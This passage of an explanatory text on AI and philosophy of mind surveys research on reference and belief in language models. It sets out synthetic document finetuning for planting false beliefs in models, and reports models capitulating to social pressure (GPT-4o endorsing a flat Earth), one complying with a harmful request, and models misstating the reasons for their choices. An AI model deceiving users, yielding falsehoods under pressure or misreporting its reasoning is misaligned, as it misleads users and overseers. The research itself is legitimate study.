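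### Borrowing words from a community

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave Putnam's worry a new form in a thought experiment, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) retell in *Agentic Large Language Models*. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts impersonating one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but fails when the other islander is facing a bear and asks for help. Bender and Koller conclude that nobody can learn what words mean from their form alone. Today's models give sensible advice about bears, so the octopus's failure is a poor guide to what models can do. One can still doubt that they know what their words mean.

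Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that a model's input consists of more than form. Suppose that ants at a picnic happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and that your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something about the mathematician Peano, even though it is false because Gödel proved this.

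Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. His knowledge of Peano can't explain the difference. He couldn't recognise Peano, and the only sentence he has read about him, which he believes, is true of Gödel instead. In the same way, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms, because he relies on people who can tell them apart.

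Suppose a model learns from the sentence Luke read and then reproduces it. The word "Peano" in its input has the same history as the word on Luke's page. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a lack of experience with Peano no more prevents the model from referring to him than it prevents Luke. The remaining question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They don't claim to have settled this, but they point out that models take part in conversations in ordinary ways. Members of the community may also need to draw the usual inferences, for example that an elm is a tree, but we should expect a model to learn such connections between words from text.

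On this account, the model's words have a better claim to refer than Ada's. Her community, if she has one, never used "tree" for trees, so she has nobody to borrow the word from. However, the argument is only about words. Mandelkern and Linzen set aside whether the *model* refers to anything, and a word can refer even if whatever produced it has no beliefs, just as a photocopy of a letter about Peano is still about Peano.

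### The intention to borrow

Saul Kripke, one of the philosophers Mandelkern and Linzen rely on, thought that to borrow a name, a speaker must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark lacks that intention, so he is not talking about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make this condition part of a general argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*.

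1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions.
2. Language models don't have such intentions.
3. So what they produce has no meaning.

The argument for the first premise uses ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. She meant the animal, so what she said is false, even though her listeners could easily take "bat" in the sense that makes it true. She needn't have thought consciously about what she meant, as long as her concept of the animal led her to speak.

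Mandelkern and Linzen accepted that some intention might be necessary, but only a very slight one, such as an intention to speak as the community does. They saw no clear argument that models have or lack this intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that such a general intention could not determine which kind of bat Sita meant.

Their second premise depends on how models work. A model first divides text into short strings called tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that "bat" gets the same numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. They add that engineers have used models of the same design on protein structures and brain scans, and that nothing in the numbers marks them as language. In training, a model learns only to predict the next token, and they say that this is what it intends, if it intends anything.

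The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each layer then updates a token's numbers using the tokens before it, so "bat" can have different numbers after "cricket" than after "fruit". This looks rather like having two concepts of a bat, which is what Hattiangadi and Schoubye required of Sita. The model may still lack intentions, but their account of how it works doesn't show that.

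Other philosophers reject the first premise. Reynolds mentions two arguments from 2025. Pepp argued that intentions are the wrong place to look for what fixes reference in a model's words, and Attah argued that both premises of the argument from communicative intentions fail.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, they need to explain how people learn so much from what models write. They answer that readers supply the meaning. We treat the text as if a competent speaker had written it, choose the interpretation that best fits our question, and often form a true belief. A reader could do the same with the ants' sentence, but it would be a strange coincidence if ants kept answering questions correctly. Models answer reliably because of how they learned from meaningful text, so any account of their words has to give that history some role.

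Ada means something by "tree" and intends to keep using the word as she always has, but nobody before her used it for trees. The model, by contrast, has words that a community already uses, but it may lack the intention to use them as that community does.

### Names that nobody had used before

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how a model's words could have meaning even if the model has no intentions of its own. A photocopy inherits its meaning from the original, even if the page fell into the machine by accident. But a model also writes sentences that nobody has written before, so it can't simply be copying. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the words in these new sentences keep the reference they had in the training text, and that the model has learned from that text what makes a sentence intelligible. A program that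 drew words at random would not have learned this, so if it happened to produce "Shakespeare wrote plays", the string would mean nothing.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object by imagining a language, English\*, with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If people had written the same texts in English\*, a model would have learned the same thing from them. They conclude that the model is sensitive only to statistical patterns that usually go with intelligible text, not to whether the text is intelligible. An externalist can accept the example without accepting that the model's words lack reference. Oscar and Twin Oscar are also the same inside, yet their word "water" refers to different liquids. If reference comes from history, the English model's words can refer to one set of things and the English\* model's to another, even though the models are the same inside.

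Names that a model invents are harder to explain as copies of earlier text. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state true facts using it. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but the training text is very unlikely to have used it for him. A model might also draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts. No earlier text could have referred to those parts, because they didn't exist. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to succeed at this task and asked what would follow if they did.

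Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people elsewhere in the process whose intentions might give the names their reference, and find a difficulty with each.

- The trainers who rate a model's answers may have given its words a purpose, but a model without this training could probably invent names too.
- The developers may have intended it to talk about the world, but a model that another team had built only to measure the probability of sentences would produce the same text.
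- The user may have intended the name to refer to whoever fits the description, but the same request could reach the model from a program that generates prompts at random.
- The reader may give the name its reference, but a reader could also find a meaning in marks that the wind had made in sand.

A simpler explanation is that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, which would also let us predict how it would answer further questions about her. An interpretivist such as Dennett would count that as evidence of genuine beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald therefore argue that anyone who thinks interpretivism might be right should become more confident that models have beliefs.

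One can explain part of the case without going so far. "Marion Starlight" may work like "Julius", Evans's name for whoever invented the zip. The words in the description borrow their reference in the ordinary way, and the name refers to whoever fits the description. But the writers of the training text did not attach the name to the description, so either the model did or it produced text in which a reader could. The invented name is good evidence about belief only for people who already think that a system has beliefs if attributing them explains its behaviour well.

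### Ada and the model compared

A model that has learned only from text resembles Ada in some ways, but the differences matter more for what its words refer to.

| | Ada | A text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of input | Signals from a program in a world without trees | Text, much of it by people who had seen trees |
| Feedback from action | Immediate: each attempt to move changes what she experiences | In training, the actual next word; later, only what users write back |
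| History | A lifetime of tree experiences, with no link to trees | No tree experiences, but an indirect link to trees through writers |
| Orderliness | One feature of the program causes all her tree experiences | Many writers, some of them wrong, joking or making things up |

Putnam's causal constraint counts against Ada referring to trees, but it leaves open whether the model does, since the people who wrote its training text connect it with trees. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a cat can cause text about cats, which then causes states in a model, and that a causal theory of content needs a reason to exclude such a chain. But the constraint can't show that the chain is enough for reference.

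Ada gets better feedback than a text-only model. She can walk up to a tree and look behind it, whereas the model has to wait for someone to write something. Developers also usually stop changing a model's internal settings after training. Helton argues that beliefs must be able to change in response to evidence, so fixed settings may seem to rule out beliefs in models. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model does adapt within a conversation, for example when a user corrects it or gives it a few examples to follow. It loses these changes in the next conversation, but people forget things too. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the beliefs active while a model is answering could meet Helton's condition, even if whatever it stores permanently could not.

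The model's input comes from many writers, which makes it less orderly than Ada's, but it is far from random. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study in which the relations among colour words in text-only models partly matched the way people see colours. They also describe a model trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but its predictions implied a street map full of impossible streets. Taxi drivers keep to sensible routes, so the data left out much of what a map contains.

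Writers likewise leave out what they think too obvious to mention, which is a problem if reference depends on a pattern of relations among words. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) holds that if a model's words refer at all, they do so through such relations. Chalmers's account of concepts as concepts of whatever plays a certain role suggests something similar. A model could be right about most of an oak's role but badly wrong about parts of it, and it might then be unclear how closely its concept matches ours. An externalist would worry less, because on that view Luke still refers to Peano despite having almost everything about him wrong.

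On Davidson's triangulation account, a thought is about the common cause of two parties' reactions. Unlike Ada, the model has other speakers who react to its words and to whom it reacts. But when a user and a text-only model discuss an oak, the nearest thing that affects them both is the text of their conversation, so the model's thought would be about words. This would change if both could respond to the oak.

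### Images, tools and computers

The leading models of 2026 no longer fit Putnam's description, because they take images as well as text, search the web, run programs and operate computers. Goldstein and Levinstein write that a vision-language model represents a picture of a cat and the word "cat" in the same space of numbers, which allows it to relate one to the other. They argue that a sceptic who is right about text-only models has therefore established very little.

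An image gives the model something like a language entry rule. Shanahan's kennel problem can still arise, because a model may match pictures with words without responding to the right thing. But researchers can test whether a particular model has this problem by showing it kennels without dogs and dogs without kennels.

Tools give a language model exit rules, which link words to actions, and they also return the results of those actions. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a model that deletes a file and then can't open it. The model's use of "file" and "delete" has had an effect in the world, and the model has received feedback from it, which is the kind of connection Bender and Koller's octopus lacked. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that this feedback usually reaches the model as more text, and that it changes the model's weights only if developers later train on the record.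 They add that the model runs no physical risk and that, as far as they know, nobody has tested whether acting in this way changes how a model represents what it talks about.

The benefit of direct contact varies from word to word. A model that works on a computer deals with files directly, so the case that its word "file" refers to files is stronger than the case that Ada's word "tree" refers to trees. The model's use of "oak" still depends on text and photographs, as does that of a person who has never left a city without trees.

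Reynolds argues that these additions matter more for correcting mistakes than for reference. A laboratory may produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" using a calibrated instrument, while a text-only model may produce it because such numbers are common in such reports. The sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases. However, the laboratory's instrument records and later checks can reveal a mistake, whereas the model has no way to detect that the figure is wrong. Its training text reflects corrections that people made in the past, but detecting a new error requires a new check.

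This explains what was troubling about Putnam's two machines better than the claim that their words don't refer. If all the apples vanished tonight, a text-only model would go on recommending apple pie, while a model that could search the news would soon stop if it did so and took account of what it found. Even so, the word "apple" might have referred to apples in both models' output all along. Reynolds predicts that each addition to a model will help only with the errors it can correct. Looking up records will help where a record was missing, and running code will help where a program might fail. Evidence that every addition improved every task equally would count against his account.

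Engineers can also deceive a model through its tools. They often test models on simulated computer networks set up to look like a real company's. In Chalmers's terms, "file" is probably a neutral word, because a file in a simulated network stores data as any other file does. A model that deletes one and reports that it has deleted a file is right, but if it also reports that it has damaged the company's accounts, it is wrong, because there is no company. The model learned the word "company" from text about real companies, so its mistake is like Ben's. Putnam's argument therefore gives no reason to reinterpret its words as true.

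## Language models taught false facts

Engineers can deceive a model about much more than a simulated network by writing thousands of false documents and training the model on them. This is the closest thing to a real experiment on a deceived reasoner. Such a model is in Truman's position. It learned its words from ordinary text, so there is little reason to reinterpret the falsehood it repeats as a truth about something else. It is harder to say whether the model believes the falsehood, and researchers have had to decide what would count as evidence.

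### Forty thousand documents about cakes

The method is called *synthetic document finetuning*. Finetuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts, which in this case are synthetic because another model writes them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used the method in *Believe It or Not* to teach a model that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C). The usual temperature is 350°F (about 175°C).

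1. They drew up a detailed description of a world in which the falsehood is true. In this world bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
2. A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as textbooks and news articles. It then proposed particular documents of each kind, wrote them and revised them.
3. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and mixed 40,000 of the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the finished model tended to bring up the fact when nobody had asked about it.
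4. They trained the model to predict this text piece by piece, as in its original training, but didn't train it to predict the tag.

The documents for one false fact came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate. The main subject was Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, which learned 24 falsehoods in separate runs. It typically learned a falsehood after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

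The variety of the documents mattered more than their realism. When Slocum and colleagues trained the model on paraphrases of the description instead, it did as well on direct questions but used the fact much less elsewhere. So a model can learn to repeat a claim without acquiring most of the other dispositions that go with believing it.

They compared finetuning with two other methods. In *prompting*, they stated the falsehood in the instructions the model reads before a conversation, choosing the most effective of twenty versions. In *mechanistic editing*, they used an algorithm called AlphaEdit to change the weights in the layer that stores an association, so that the model links "the optimal temperature for cake baking" to 450 instead of 350.

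### How deep the belief goes

A model can say that cakes bake at 450°F without believing it. Slocum and colleagues, who named Dennett among their influences, wanted to measure *belief depth*, or how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They tested whether the model used the fact in other tasks, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally the way it represents true statements.

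Tests of whether a model uses a falsehood in other tasks suit a dispositionalist or an interpretivist. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe temperature-related safety rules for a bakery, and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the falsehood or the truth. The finetuned models regularly relied on the falsehoods they had learned. One taught that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The edited models mostly failed these tests, but the prompted ones did well, so the tests don't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is following its instructions.

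The prompted and finetuned models responded differently when challenged. In one test, the researchers told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model then correctly said that Kansas voters had rejected a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections, but the finetuned model still said that it had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. In another test, a second model argued against the falsehood over four turns, and the finetuned models often argued back, citing details of the invented world.

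More time to think made little difference. The researchers also finetuned Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model that can reason at length before answering, and pressed it to examine its beliefs for contradictions. In one case, it noted that the usual advice is to bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on 450°F. Models changed their position while reasoning in at most a tenth of cases.

How well a fact survived depended largely on how plausible it had been to begin with.

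| Kind of falsehood | Example | Under challenge | Can a specially trained probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gives way | Yes |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly holds | Yes |
| Event before the model's training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly holds | No, for three of five facts |
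| Event after the data ends | The December 2024 uprising against Syria's president failed | Mostly holds | No |

The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could pick out the law as the error when the researchers showed it a passage stating the law and asked what was wrong. Schwitzgebel could say that this model, like Juliet, is in between believing and not believing.

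Helton holds that a belief must be able to change in response to evidence, which may seem to conflict with counting resistance as a sign of belief. Sheryl, who can't stop believing that the market is on Fridays, would get a perfect score for robustness. But the debating model offered mainly arguments, and the finetuned model gave up the falsehood much more often when a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth. This is some evidence that it meets Helton's condition. However, it may simply defer to whatever a search returns, since a model without the false training moved towards the falsehood to a similar extent when the search results supported it.

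### Looking inside the model

A representationalist will want to know how the model stores the fact. Slocum and colleagues used a *probe*, a simple classifier that sorts statements into true and false based on a model's internal activity. They trained it on 200 statements unrelated to the implanted facts, each putting something in the right or wrong category, such as classing a Colombian airline as a company or as something else. They then applied it to the implanted facts. After finetuning, the probe classified most of the falsehoods as true and the corresponding truths as false. The exceptions were the falsehoods that most directly contradicted basic knowledge.

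Prompted models gave much the same result, although they readily gave up the false claim when told to examine it. Either this kind of representation isn't enough for belief, or the model briefly represents as true any claim it is going along with.

In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained new probes to separate true from false across these and 20 further subjects, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The last column of the table shows that these probes detected all but the most plausible falsehoods.

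The model may still have believed the falsehoods it represented differently. The implanted truths were there to stop the probe from simply detecting synthetic text, but the probe could have detected other quirks of the false documents. One of the features it used responds to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests something short of belief. Others respond to what is normal or conventional. These may only reflect that the false documents often described their claims as surprising, and a person can remember that a fact surprised her without doubting it.

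*What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that training a model on falsehoods makes true and false statements in general harder to separate with a linear probe. If so, a probe might misclassify an implanted fact partly because the model no longer distinguishes true from false as clearly.

### Whether the model is only pretending

A model might answer questions about a claim without believing it. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* raises this problem for the measures that Rowan Wang and colleagues proposed in April 2025, when they described an earlier version of the method. Their measures were two kinds of multiple-choice question, an open question, and a task in which the model reasons about which of two claims is true. Models did fairly well on the multiple-choice questions when the prompt merely stated the falsehood.

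The critic finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents containing the false claim that honey spoils quickly because of its sugar. (The sugar actually helps to preserve it.) The critic then instructed an ordinary copy of the model to pretend that the claim was true. The pretending model scored 100 per cent on all four measures, higher than the finetuned one. A model instructed to pretend presumably doesn't believe the claim, so a perfect score on these measures can't establish belief.

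The critic considers the reply that the measures may be reliable as long as nobody tells the model to pretend. A pregnancy test, for comparison, works for people who use it normally, even though someone can fool it by adding hormones to the sample. The critic accepts this reply for models that nobody has tampered with. But a method for implanting beliefs might itself work by teaching the model to pretend, and then the measures would give the wrong answer in exactly the cases where researchers need them.

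The critic proposed looking for cases in which pretending would hurt someone. A model that wants to protect people should stop pretending if a user is about to drink bleach, whereas one that really believed bleach was a sports drink would recommend it. This test uses Stalnaker's idea that we can infer a belief from an action only if we know what the agent wants. The test gave no clear result, because the model finetuned on the bleach claim scored low too. A reader of the post pointed out that this model had also done badly on the ordinary measures, so it had probably never learned the claim.

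Slocum and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their own models. A model told to pretend did well on direct questions but much worse when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. When a false answer would have caused real harm, the pretending model kept to the falsehood much less often than the finetuned model did, both for subtle errors and for events before the end of its training data. This is good evidence that finetuning does more than teach a model to follow an implicit instruction to pretend. It isn't conclusive, because it rests on the assumption that avoiding harm takes priority over any pretence. The forum critic had seen another model, DeepSeek's R1, comply with a harmful request even after a label marked the setting as fictional.

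Slocum and colleagues also tried to make the model suspicious during training by beginning every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The model could recognise such documents as untrustworthy when asked, yet the warning weakened only the most implausible beliefs. A person may similarly remember a striking detail from an article and forget that it was a hoax.

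Training a model to pretend had a very different effect. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which it was told that certain claims were false and that it must act as if they were true. When they removed these instructions, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. So the same falsehood can produce something like a belief or something like a pretence, depending on how the model learns it.

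### Beliefs that last one conversation

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for every set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model, Qwen3-8B, to believe whatever appears between certain markers in its instructions. They trained it on documents written as if thousands of falsehoods were true, with the relevant falsehood stated before each document, and tested it on falsehoods that were not in its training.

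An answer counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned where it came from, even in its reasoning. By this standard, the original model believed 9 per cent of new falsehoods on simple questions. The rate rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. When a user pushed back, however, the model held to its claims less well than a model finetuned on the single fact.

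Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" dispositionally, to mean that the model behaves as if it believes. They also looked for internal signs of disbelief using the *Jacobian lens*, which translates a model's internal states into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words came up often when the original model read a false claim, but in the trained model they came up hardly more often for false claims than for true ones.

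The researchers then rewarded the model for not mentioning its source, and its scores rose further. They warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, because the training targeted what the scores measure. Similarly, an employee who stops saying "head office tells us that the product is safe" and starts saying "the product is safe" may have been convinced, or may have learned what her manager likes to hear.

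### What Qwen would say

A model usually answers as a *persona*, a character such as a named helpful assistant, so its answers may express the persona's beliefs rather than the model's. If the persona has a false belief, a model that only predicts what the persona would say will state the falsehood while internally representing the truth.

In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026), researchers finetuned Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 mistakenly believes a certain claim. In one run, the documents said that Qwen3 wrongly denies that lipoic acid helps a particular enzyme work. The researchers then asked the model both what Qwen3 believes and what is true, and varied the instructions. Some told the model that it was Qwen3, one told it that it was Claude, one told it to play the role of Qwen3, and one condition had no instructions.

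If the model predicts what its persona would say, it should make the mistake when answering as Qwen3 but not when answering as Claude. If the model is the persona, and the persona knows everything the model knows, it should give the true answer under either name, because the documents also stated the truth.

The results fell between these predictions. The model said that Qwen3 holds the false belief under every set of instructions. It asserted the falsehood as true more often when told that it was Qwen3, and most often when told to play the role of Qwen3. But even as Qwen3, it often gave the true answer, especially when the falsehood could hurt someone, as with the claim that a toxic nickel compound forms only at high temperatures. When the researchers put some of the documents in the conversation instead of training the model on them, it accepted that Qwen3 held the belief but never adopted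 the belief itself.

In a related test, the researchers taught the model facts about 2025 and also told it that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. A good predictor of Qwen3 should then claim not to know the facts. The model declined to answer on these grounds 5 per cent of the time as Qwen3, 2 per cent as Claude and 17 per cent when playing the role, compared with between 36 and 56 per cent before it learned the facts. Learning the facts therefore affected its answers far more than being told that its persona couldn't know them.

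The researchers had thought a much stronger effect was plausible, and they regard the result as negative. They conclude that the model is mostly well described as just being Qwen3, with some tendency to predict Qwen3. Even that tendency may instead come from the model taking "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to act the part. A reader of the post suggested that personality traits would make a cleaner test than false statements, which training has taught models to avoid.

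The design can distinguish a false belief about an enzyme from a true belief about Qwen3's opinions, because the two predict different answers once the name changes. No such test was possible for Ada, whose signals fit a false belief about a tree and a true belief about a program equally well. *When role playing do models believe what they say* describes a similar comparison using historical figures. A model playing Darwin considers claims that are all false by today's standards, though people of his time believed some of them. If the model's internal states represent the claims believed in Darwin's time as true and the others as false, those states follow the character's opinions.

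### Talked out of arithmetic

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, turn from whether a model can acquire a false belief to whether it holds on to the truths it starts with. They call a belief *core* if much else depends on it. Quine pictured our beliefs as a web, in which giving up a central one forces changes throughout. Wittgenstein thought that some certainties, such as that I have hands, work like hinges, which must stay fixed for enquiry to be possible. Sokol and colleagues expect a core belief to survive social pressure and general sceptical arguments, even ones the believer can't answer.

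Eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 each had five 20-turn conversations about each of five propositions: that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that astronauts landed on the Moon, that evolution is true, that the Earth is round, and that 2 + 2 = 4. The user appealed to friendship, questioned whether a language model can know anything, exploited earlier concessions and criticised how the model argued. None of this was evidence against the propositions. A model "capitulated" if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement.

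Every model gave in on every proposition in at least one run. The earlier models usually did so within three to eight turns, some of them simply because the user said that friends should trust each other. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat, it explained that ships vanish over the horizon because of haze. The newer models resisted appeals to friendship much better but were still vulnerable to philosophical arguments. They conceded that their confidence was only a product of statistics, applied this concession to particular facts, and finally gave up the fact they had been defending.

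Sokol and colleagues conclude that these propositions did not function as core beliefs under the conditions they tested. They take a functionalist approach, in which a model has a belief-like commitment if it endorses a proposition, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it. Their test also requires the model to be more willing to give up a recently accepted premise than to give up arithmetic. Similarly, a person who can't answer Zeno's argument that motion is impossible still concludes that the argument must be wrong somewhere. When the models capitulated, none of them reasoned this way.

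The standard was strict, since a single lapse in five long conversations counted. The researchers didn't test people in the same conversations, and some people might also agree that the Earth is flat just to end the conversation. The researchers also didn't compare the five propositions with trivial ones, so they showed that the models sometimes fail to protect central beliefs, but not whether the models protect those beliefs more than others.

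Slocum's models held on to an implanted falsehood about cakes through a debate, but the models Sokol and colleagues tested gave up their belief in arithmetic under pressure. We can't tell from these results which belief is firmer, because the models and the kinds of pressure were different. Slocum's debaters pointed out contradictions for four turns, while Sokol and colleagues kept up friendship and scepticism for twenty.

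Hume's doubts suggest another reason for caution. He presumably kept trusting his chair to hold him while he had them, and a model might likewise express doubt about a claim while still relying on it. The conversations recorded only what the models said about 2 + 2 = 4 after they gave in to the sceptic. One could test whether they had stopped believing it by asking them to add up a restaurant bill.

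## Whether a model's conduct matches what it says

Asking a model to add up a restaurant bill would test whether it does what it says about arithmetic. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran a much larger test of this kind. They asked whether an observer who has seen some of a model's answers about a case can infer how strongly the model believes something, and then predict what it will decide when the question takes a different form.

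### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases from each of three domains. In each case the model had to judge something that the information in front of it left open:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given a profile from a US health survey with details such as age, diet and diabetes;
- whether a certain player is a werewolf in Werewolf, a game in which some players secretly work against the rest, given a transcript of the play so far;
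- which of two groups in a social science experiment gave the higher average response, given what each group had seen.

Each case came with sixteen questions. Three asked how likely something was, such as a patient having a disease, with the answer given as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these also indicated how sure the model needed to be, in one of three ways. Some gave a threshold, such as a probability of at least one third. Some described missing a sick patient as twice as bad as screening a healthy one. Others offered a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. All three imply the same threshold of one third for someone who wants the best result on average.

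Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number, *z*, lies behind all sixteen answers about a case. It runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. The probability that the model states should vary a little around *z*. For each decision, the chance that the model says yes should follow this formula:

logit(chance of yes) = *a* + *b* × logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, so a probability of 50 per cent, with odds of 1 to 1, has a logit of 0. In this formula, the more strongly the model believes that the patient is ill, the more likely it is to say yes to screening. *b* is always positive and sets how sharply the model switches from no to yes as its belief grows, while *a* helps to set where the switch happens. Both can differ between questions but not between patients, so only *z* can explain why the model answers the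 same question differently for two patients.

They estimated *a* and *b* from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, and then did the reverse. They didn't use the facts about the patient to infer *z*, so a model that was wrong about most patients could still do well on this test.

Smolin and Wilder scored the predictions by *concordance*. Among pairs of cases in which the model gave different answers to the same question, concordance is the share that the prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The most capable of the nine models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the weak ones scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the strongest models, the formula also worked well on a domain and a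 type of wording that they had left out when fitting it.

### Saying 60 per cent and refusing the bet

Suppose a model says a patient has a 60 per cent chance of having kidney disease, then refuses a bet that wins two points if the patient has it and loses one if not. By that estimate, accepting would gain the model an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. The refusal may seem to show that the model didn't mean what it said about the 60 per cent.

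The formula allows another explanation. Call the degree of belief at which a model is equally likely to accept or refuse its threshold. If *b* is 3, the odds that it accepts are the odds of its belief divided by the odds of its threshold, cubed. A belief of 60 per cent has odds of 1.5, and a threshold of one third has odds of 0.5. Dividing gives 3, and cubing gives odds of 27 to 1, or a 96 per cent chance of accepting. The table compares this model with one whose threshold is 75 per cent. (The thresholds and the value of *b* are invented.)

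| Degree of belief | Chance of accepting, threshold one third | Chance of accepting, threshold 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | under 1% |
| 60% | 96% | 11% |
| 80% | over 99% | 70% |
| 90% | over 99% | 96% |

The second model usually refuses a good bet at 60 per cent, but its decisions still depend on its degree of belief, and an observer who knew its threshold could predict them well. It may be misapplying the odds, or it may be averse to losses. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether such caution is irrational. As Chisholm pointed out with his umbrella example, what someone does depends on what she wants as well as what she believes. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model's "60 per cent" did not express a real degree of belief. Stronger evidence would be a pattern of accepting and refusing bets that bore no relation to the figures the model gave.

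Weaker models had thresholds that shifted with the wording, and they often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to take an equivalent decision. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models. The best models' stated probabilities alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive success that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other answers.

These beliefs differ from the woman's belief that there is milk in her fridge, because the model has never heard of the patient and has to form an opinion on the spot. To test how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times without giving a figure, then asked for five estimates after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in a model's estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two copies of one model can therefore read the same file and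 reach different degrees of belief, although one copy's answers still help to predict the other's. For a dispositionalist, this suggests that some beliefs belong to the model in general and others only to the copy having a particular conversation.

### The reason given and the reason inferred

A model's explanation of its own choice is less reliable than the probability it states about a patient. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave models two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The models had to choose one and name the attribute that mattered most.

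Freedman and Toni used each model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. Suppose these weights are 3 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.8 for durability, and the two drugs are equal on the fourth attribute.

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | A's lead in levels | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | high | medium | +1 | 3 | +3 |
| Safety | low | high | −2 | 1 | −2 |
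| Durability | high | low | +2 | 0.8 | +1.6 |

The total is 2.6 in favour of drug A, and efficacy contributes most. If the model chooses A and says durability decided it, its stated reason doesn't match the one inferred from its behaviour. In this invented case, we could test which is right by hiding one attribute at a time. Without efficacy, the total falls to −0.4 and the model should switch to B, but without durability it should still choose A.

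Across four model families, the inferred attribute weights predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices, but the attribute the model named as its reason matched the inferred one only 61.0 per cent of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a random guess is right half the time between two drugs and less often among four attributes. Mismatches were also more common when the top two attributes were close, at 42 per cent in the closest quarter of cases compared with 11 per cent where one attribute was clearly ahead.

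However, not all the mismatches were close calls. In 314 cases where the stated and inferred reasons differed, Freedman and Toni removed each attribute in turn. Removing the inferred one changed the model's choice 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 36.0 per cent for the stated one. The stated reason thus had some influence, but usually less than the inferred one.

Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have at most a weak, "superficial" kind of belief, a term they borrow from Schwitzgebel, who applies it to dispositional views like his own. Freedman and Toni's results are compatible with those of Smolin and Wilder. A doctor can know that a patient is probably ill, act accordingly, and still be wrong about which symptom convinced her. So a model's mistaken account of its reasons is poor evidence that it lacks the belief it acted on.

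### Tracing the belief inside

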